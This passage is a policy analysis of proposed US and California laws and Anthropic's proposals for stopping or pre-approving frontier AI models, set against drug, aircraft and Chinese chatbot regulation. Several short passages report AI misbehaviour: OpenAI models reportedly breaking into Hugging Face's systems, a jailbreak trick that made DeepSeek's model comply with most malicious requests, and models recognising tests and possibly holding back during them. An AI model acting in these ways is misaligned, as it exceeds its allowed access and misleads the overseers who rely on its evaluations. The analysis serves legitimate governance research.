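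Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator with a federal licence. The evaluator would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, a model with enormous medical or commercial benefits could pass while posing a substantial risk, and there is no agreed way to measure benefits and risks on one scale.

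The evaluator could see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Because the company would pick its evaluator, evaluators would have a commercial reason to be lenient. To discourage this, the bill would revoke an evaluator's licence if its clients' models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the client ignored.

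An evaluator that concluded a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The evaluator could not stop the model, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use, with or without a referral.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million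 a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The bill leaves unclear what "imminent" adds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The Secretary could argue that any model on sale with the abilities needed for an attack poses a "present" risk, even if nobody is planning one. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something narrower, or it would have left out "imminent". Under that narrower reading, officials could not stop a model for its abilities alone and would have to wait until somebody was about to use them in an attack.

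The definition of catastrophic risk is wider than California's in that it includes giving somebody who is developing a cyber weapon help that isn't publicly available, even if that person directs the model throughout. Developers would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

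These rules would have corrected much of what Anthropic complained about in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took its models off the market by letter. Under the bill, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. But Lutnick cited a different ground, that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models. A future Secretary could probably still send an export control letter on that ground and avoid the hearing, the 45-day limit and the burden of proof.

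The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for evaluators. Once the first evaluator with room for a client had its licence, developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the hiring requirement would probably not have applied before 2028. The sponsors' summary includes no similar delay for the emergency orders.

### What the bill would do to state laws

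The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general consumer protection laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and control over their own purchasing.

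The June draft had a much broader clause. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to it, now supports the bill because of the narrower wording. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposes overriding state safeguards and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

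The second complaint seems more serious for stopping a release. California's protection for whistleblowers might survive the federal law, but if Congress displaced most of the duties in SB 53, employees would have fewer violations to report. The bill's licensed evaluators would make up for some of this loss, but only at the very largest companies.

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

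On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The House committees have the version that she and Obernolte introduced in July.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would instead put the Department of Homeland Security in charge and let it order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill would also require incident reports (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as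 OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

Its most distinctive requirement is that developers of the most advanced systems have the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. For a hosted model this is mostly sensible engineering, and Anthropic managed it within hours in June. But unless the duty is limited to copies the developer controls, it could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models.

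Congress would have to choose between the two House bills or divide the powers between them, because the FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Secretary issue orders against imminent catastrophic risk. Either bill would also have to pass the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led talks on AI legislation. Most bills need 60 votes there, so either one would need support from Democrats such as Klobuchar as well as Republicans.

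In California, a report for Governor Newsom on 18 November examined emergency shutdown orders. SB 53 gives no official the power to issue them, so the legislature would have to create it. A state order could matter a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act might allow a state to have such a power. Its clause on state laws does not mention emergency orders, and its rule that section 8 is the only route binds only federal officials. A developer facing a California order would argue that Congress intended a single national emergency procedure. That argument would be stronger if the Commerce Secretary had already examined the model and decided to leave it on sale.

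A California bill would also place independent safety auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor might discover a danger weeks before a launch, but stopping the launch would still require someone with the power to act on the finding.

### Anthropic's proposals from June to November

Anthropic published its first proposal on 10 June, two days before the export control order against its models. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants outsiders to test the models, and wants the release of any that fail "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

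Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* outlines a framework for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would need an independent evaluator to review their risk reports. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe in one of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

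The phrase "block or deter" covers both orders and fines. Anthropic would tie fines to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations, which makes it harder for a rich company to treat them as a cost of doing business. It also suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluation methods improve.

In October, Anthropic drafted a bill with a much narrower power, under which only a court could block a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds closely match those in the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would decide before the block instead of reviewing it afterwards. Anthropic's experience with the June order may explain why it preferred a judge, although it had already asked for safeguards against political favouritism two days before the order. Requiring an imminent risk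 is a bigger change, because the June framework required only a significant one.

Amodei went further in November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both of these measures would take effect much earlier than a rule about launches, and the wait would apply to work that customers never see. He still opposed a general pause.

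| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | House bill, not passed |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | Significant risk of catastrophe in one of four areas | Company proposal |
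| Anthropic's October draft | A court | Imminent risk above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Company's draft bill |
| Amodei's November essay | The government | Risky training | Personal essay |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework differ most in which companies they cover and in how much of the procedure they spell out.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's June framework, in outline |
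|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Above 10^25 FLOP, from companies above a revenue or research threshold |
| Who tests | The developer; a licensed evaluator assesses very large developers | The developer and at least one independent evaluator |
| Deadline | 72 hours to refer an imminent danger; orders last 45 or 90 days | Left open |
| If the deadline passes | The developer may launch or resume | Left open |
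| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court | Safeguards against arbitrary decisions, with no court named |
| Internal use | An order can suspend it | Risk reports; the power to block covers deployment |
| State law | Overridden in three areas | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong |

### Whether Anthropic is helping itself

The day the June framework came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, who had publicly defended the order against Anthropic's models, made a similar charge about the November essay. Axios reported in December that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

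The suspicion has some basis. A company as large as Anthropic can pay for evaluators and security staff more easily than a competitor that has just crossed the threshold. Anthropic's proposed 10^25 threshold would also cover models that the FRONTIER Act does not. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic intended to give its proposals "substantial financial backing".

The framework itself is a partial answer. It exempts startups unless they have large AI revenues or research budgets, and Anthropic would be among the first companies to have a model blocked. It also says the rules should "prevent government overreach and protect innovation", and it opposes replacing state laws with a weaker federal one, although a single weak law would be cheaper for Anthropic to follow.

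Amodei's own explanation is mainly about timing. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly how the risks would appear, so strict rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first. He thinks Mythos Preview showed that the risks were real. This is a better answer to the charge that Anthropic is exaggerating a distant danger than to the charge that the rules would favour the company.

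The waiting period may be the best test of that second charge, because its effect on competition depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means stronger than any model on the market, mainly the leading companies would have to wait, which would give the others time to catch up. If it means stronger than the same company's previous model, a company in second place would also have to wait just as it was closing the gap. It would be hard to argue that a draft using the first definition protects the leaders.

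### A test with a deadline but no veto

A law can require a test and a waiting period before a model's release without giving anyone the power to block the release. Suppose an outside evaluator had to test every frontier model within 60 days, after which the developer could launch it. If the evaluator reported on day 59 that the model could help criminals shut down hospitals, the developer could still lawfully launch it on day 61.

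The report would still be useful. It might lead executives to change their minds or customers to hesitate, and injured people could later use it to show that the company had known of the danger. An official with a separate power to block the model could also use the report, but would have only two days to read it, hear from the company and write an order that could survive a court challenge.

A developer could make this worse without breaking any obvious rule. If the 60 days start when it submits the model, it gains from answering questions slowly, supplying an early version or granting full access only in the last week. The evaluator might then run out of time and report that it could not determine whether the model was safe, which would allow the launch to go ahead.

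Inconclusive reports may be common at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework have the same problem, since both depend on evaluators who can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one. When tests are weaker, the outcome depends more on how the law treats an inconclusive result.

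The usual reason for a deadline is that an overworked or hostile agency could otherwise block a product by never replying. Other laws address this danger while still letting the reviewer say no. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the trial on hold.

Merger law is closer to what a frontier AI law might need. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The reviewing agency has to ask a judge to block the deal, but it can demand more documents on its own. The merger then cannot proceed until the companies have supplied them and another waiting period has passed, so companies that stall delay their own deal. A law on AI models could similarly start the 60 days only once the evaluator had full access to the final model.

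It could also delay the launch for perhaps two weeks after an adverse report, while a named official decided whether to issue an order. The official would have to give reasons either way. Giving a private evaluator even a temporary veto would raise objections, since a company chosen and paid by one developer would be using public power. But a short hold would give the official time to act and would expire if the official did nothing.

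The FRONTIER Act sets no artificial deadline for the evaluator, but it also does not tie the evaluation to the launch. A very large developer could release a new model a month after one assessment report and five months before the next. Its evaluator has continuous access and might warn of a danger before the launch. Even then, the sponsors' summary gives no deadline for the Secretary's decision, and the launch would go ahead in the meantime.

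Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, because a wait of 60 or 90 days achieves little unless someone uses it to learn about the model and can act on the findings. His proposals for evaluators inside the laboratories and a power to block risky training could meet those conditions, but a law that adopted only the wait would mostly delay the developer's work.

### The March launch under two proposals

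Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's June framework could be fully in force by the invented developer's launch on 1 March 2027, but the contrast between them is clearer if we assume both have been law for a few years by then.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably not need an evaluator. Its revenue of a little over $500 million a year is about $1.5 billion over 36 months, far below the $5 billion that makes a developer "very large". The developer would count as "large" if it had spent $1 billion on AI in that time, which is likely for a company training models at this scale. So the bill's main source of outside warning would be missing, even though the model is well above the compute threshold.

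The Under Secretary would still learn of the hacking ability before the public did. The developer must publish its test results by the time it deploys the model, which probably happens when its trusted partners start work on 15 February. If the partners had agreed to confidentiality for security reasons, the developer could delay publication until 1 March but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by 15 February.

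That leaves two weeks. If the Commerce Secretary issued a provisional order on 26 February, it would expire on 12 April. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July. The developer could try to end the matter sooner by strengthening its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It would have little reason to defy the order, since a penalty of up to $10 million a day could exceed California's maximum fine for a single violation within hours.

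The main question at the hearing would probably be whether the harm was imminent. The Secretary would point to the launch date and argue that millions of people were about to get a tool for serious cyberattacks. The developer would answer that its safeguards block most misuse, and that few hacks cause $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. If the judge decided that an attack itself had to be imminent, the Secretary could easily lose.

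Anthropic's June framework would make a block more likely. The model is above 10^25 FLOP, and the framework would cover the company if more than $500 million of its revenue came from AI. An independent evaluator would have to review the company's work on cyber risk. To block the release, officials would then need to show a significant risk of catastrophe, but not that anybody was about to cause one. The framework does not settle whether the developer would have to wait if the evaluator were still working on 1 March.

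The October draft would help the developer much more. Before any customer had used the model, the government would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent. Test results can show what a model can do, but they are weak evidence of whether criminals are ready to use it. A judge might well allow the launch and block the model only after the first serious attack.

All this assumes that the developer hosts the model. If it plans to publish the weights instead, the Secretary has a better case for acting early, but the FRONTIER Act's time limits could let the developer publish before a final order. A February order would hold the weights back only until 12 April, and the developer could then publish them if the final order came even one day late.

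## What mandatory approval would gain and cost

In spring 2026, the Trump administration briefly considered going further than a stop order. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. The White House soon softened this, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval.

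Regulators already run approval systems for medicines, aircraft and, in China, public chatbots. All three have had failures or costs that bear on AI.

### Medicines

American drug regulation began without an approval step. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that a 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Congress did not require companies to submit safety evidence before sale until 1938, after a medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that in many industries, strict outside checks likewise came only after serious accidents.

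A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, usually in three phases. The FDA then decides whether the drug is safe enough for its purpose and whether there is "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA used to expect two well-controlled trials, but its default is now one trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*.

The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications for new kinds of drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Under FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, this period starts 60 days after the application arrives, so a standard review takes about a year. The trials take much longer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that the whole regulatory path takes seven to eight years.

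The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx through this process. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, an FDA safety scientist told the Senate that before approval, one of the manufacturer's studies had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks, yet the original label did not mention the risk. Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His superior disputed the estimates at the same hearing, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported, but Graham's most conservative figure was still nearly 28,000.

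Graham blamed this partly on the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided later whether to act against it, so acting meant admitting a mistake. An AI regulator could have the same problem if one office both cleared models and later handled reports about them.

Vioxx was an extreme case, but regulators often learn about a drug's dangers after approving it. About a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Most of these actions were new warnings, so they do not show that the approvals were wrong.

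### Aircraft

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. Under the FAA's unusually precise standard, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Castro says safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, though much of that time overlaps with design and test flights.

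The best-known recent failure of mandatory approval is the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and left much of the checking to Boeing employees. A single faulty sensor could cause a new control program to force the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the plane keep flying until after the second.

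### China's rules for public chatbots

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Legally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator's consent before they launch. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The last rule is sensible, and other regulators could copy it, because without it a model that refused everything would pass.

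China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system does not stop an industry from growing. But it can be slow and opaque. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

The tests also focus on what a chatbot writes, including political content that the Communist Party forbids, rather than on what the model could help someone do. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, but DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so others could check the result.

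### What carries over to AI models

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's veto matters most before the regulator uses it. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have gathered for itself, so the company tests more. The AI Now Institute (2024) similarly thinks the FDA's main lesson for AI is how to make companies produce information. This pressure to test should carry over well to frontier AI. So should the incentive to be honest with a regulator that will soon judge the company's next product, since frontier developers produce a new model every few months.

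It is harder to define what an approval would cover for an AI model than for a drug. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers keep changing a model and the tools around it. The 737 MAX case suggests that even aviation regulators struggle to decide when a modified product needs a new review.

Measurement is harder still. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to look for it, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers tend to look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Banks went through stress tests before 2008, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

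Rare failures would be hard to find even if testers knew what to look for. Suppose a model does something disastrous in a fraction q of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, and getting that chance below 5% takes about 3/q tests. For a failure that happens once in a million uses, that means about three million tests, all closely resembling real use. A popular model could reach a million uses within hours.

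Aircraft engineers calculate a plane's risk from the known failure rates of its parts instead of flying it for three billion hours. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts. There is also no agreed target for the result, because no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that this poor match was perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, though they thought regulators might overcome it with experience. Tests of hacking ability have improved since then, and British and American officials can now count how often a model breaks into a simulated network. But these tests measure what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with it. An approval standard for AI would therefore probably have to limit abilities and require safeguards, rather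 than set a maximum chance of disaster as aviation standards do.

### The trade-off as an inequality

Approval is worth having for a given model if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay plus the cost of mistakes:

**p × d × H > C × T + (1 − p) × f × F**

- p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe if the developer released it as planned.
- d is the chance that a review would catch the danger and prevent the harm.
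- H is the harm, in dollars.
- C is the cost of each day's delay, and T is the number of days.
- f is the chance that the review would wrongly block a safe model, and F is the cost of doing so.

This example uses invented figures for the developer that plans to launch its model in March. If p is one in 1,000, d is 50% and H is $100 billion, the review prevents an expected $50 million of harm. If the review lasts 30 days and each day of delay costs $1 million, the delay costs $30 million. A 1% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, at a cost of $1 billion, adds about $10 million. The expected benefit of approval, $50 million, is therefore greater than its expected cost of about $40 million.

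That is a narrow win, and changing one figure can reverse it.

| Change | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Review catches 30% of dangers | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| Review takes a year | $50 million | $375 million | No |
| Review wrongly blocks 3% of safe models | $50 million | $60 million | No |
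| Chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 | $500 million | $40 million | Yes |

With the other figures fixed, the review has to catch about 40% of dangers to break even. The result depends even more on the chance of catastrophe, about which informed people disagree by far more than a factor of ten. I would not trust any total from such a formula, and legislators shouldn't either.

 The formula is more useful for showing which disagreements matter.

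The calculation leaves out the cost of the reviewers and any drop in p because companies take more care before a review. It also ignores that many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster they could not recover from. And d should include only the dangers that would otherwise be missed. If voluntary testing already catches 30% of dangers, a compulsory review that catches 50% prevents only another $20 million of harm, and the extra delay could easily cost more than that.

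### How much a review would catch

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

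Whether a model can recognise a test matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails or behaves well, the tester learns less, because the model may have held back. So d is probably higher for a model that criminals could misuse than for one that might act against its developer's wishes. It would be a mistake for a law to treat a clean result as equally good evidence in both cases.

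Wrongful blocks depend on the tests too. A reviewer who is afraid of missing a danger can raise d by rejecting every doubtful model, but this also raises f. The reviewer may well favor rejection, because the public blames officials for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices a useful product they kept off the market.

### The cost of waiting

Castro's best argument is that developers replace their models every few months, while federal reviews often take years. He would rather give CAISI more money and let it work with companies voluntarily, which might catch many of the same dangers with less delay. He adds that attackers already exploit badly written and outdated software without advanced AI, so governments should concentrate on fixing that software.

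The argument about time holds for a drug-style review, as the year-long case in the table shows, but a law could limit the review to 30 days. Castro's title is also too strong. He wants CAISI to test models and develop safeguards, which makes sense only if its tests find real dangers, and a compulsory review would then find some of them too. His stronger point is that a compulsory review might not find many more dangers than voluntary testing does. That depends on whether developers keep cooperating when the results are bad, and there is not yet a public case of a developer refusing to cooperate with voluntary testing.

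A short time limit on reviews requires enough reviewers. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way that supports mandatory vetting, gives CAISI's budget as $15 million. Without a veto, a staff shortage lets models through, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns about OpenAI's proposal. Under an approval rule, the same shortage would delay every model in the queue. In the hypothetical case, the benefit disappears once the review takes more than 40 days.

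Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. If CAISI reviewed 20 models a year, that would come to $5 million per model, which is small compared with the other costs.

Delay also hurts the people who would use a model to repair software before attackers find the flaws. Sexton proposes giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first. If this halved the daily cost of delay in the invented case, the total cost would fall to about $25 million, and even a review that caught only 30% of dangers would be worth its cost. Early access has its own risks, because partners can leak a model and somebody has to choose them. Still, it seems the most promising way to reduce the cost of approval, since it does not require better tests.

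### Political abuse and capture

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) worries most about who would hold the veto. It expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the temptation would be especially strong with a product people use to express themselves. Castro asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases.

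This fear has some basis in drug regulation. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge found in 2013 that the secretary had acted for political reasons and ordered the government to lift the restriction. An AI developer that had to wait more than a year for such a ruling would lose most of the value of its model.

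The reply is that the government can already do this. The Cato Institute itself concedes that a formal system set up by Congress would be better in some ways than the present one, because officials would have to give technical reasons in public and companies could appeal. It wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, which is not an endorsement of mandatory approval. Both sides want published rules, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to wait when no official has found a problem.

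Large companies could also capture the regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's influence over the rules partly because Anthropic is winning the race those rules would govern. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that approval works best in an industry with only a few large firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. In that case, an agency might have little reason to object if its paperwork kept smaller competitors out.

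Exempting small developers helps, but a regulator could still become too close to the large ones. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because they knew the aircraft best, and AI reviewers would depend on developers for the same reason. Sexton admits that paid private evaluators might be too lenient and that a government agency would be more exposed to pressure from the White House. He does not claim to have a design that avoids both problems.

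### The supporters' case, and races between companies

Supporters of mandatory approval point out that someone already decides whether a model is released. Just Security proposes a power to pause a model before wide release if it crosses a set threshold of harm, rather than relying on a company's restraint. Developers would remain free to train and refine the model. Sexton adds that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public gets them. He wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and, where possible, reversible.

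This is a good case for giving someone the legal power to stop a model, but a weaker one for making every developer wait for approval, because a well-designed stop order could also replace reliance on a company's goodwill with public rules. The strongest reason to require approval is that a stop order can come too late. For open weights, nearly the whole value of d has to come from a check before release. For a hosted model, approval prevents only the extra harm done before officials would have noticed and acted.

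Supporters can also point to competition, since Karpf and Amodei agree that commercial pressure can push companies to lower their safety standards. A developer that delays alone may lose customers to a less careful one, but a rule that makes all developers wait removes much of that penalty. C is also smaller than a developer's own accounts suggest, because sales that move from one company to another are not a loss to society.

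In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Compulsory approval would add little if this worked well enough, but Amodei is asking for legislation, which suggests he does not think it is enough.

A national rule cannot bind developers abroad, and Castro expects them to gain at American companies' expense. That would raise the cost of the rule. It would also reduce d, because a comparable foreign model could cause the harm the review was meant to prevent. Other countries might adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and became stricter over time, contrary to the usual prediction of a race to the bottom. But that change took decades, and the best Chinese models are only months behind American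 ones.
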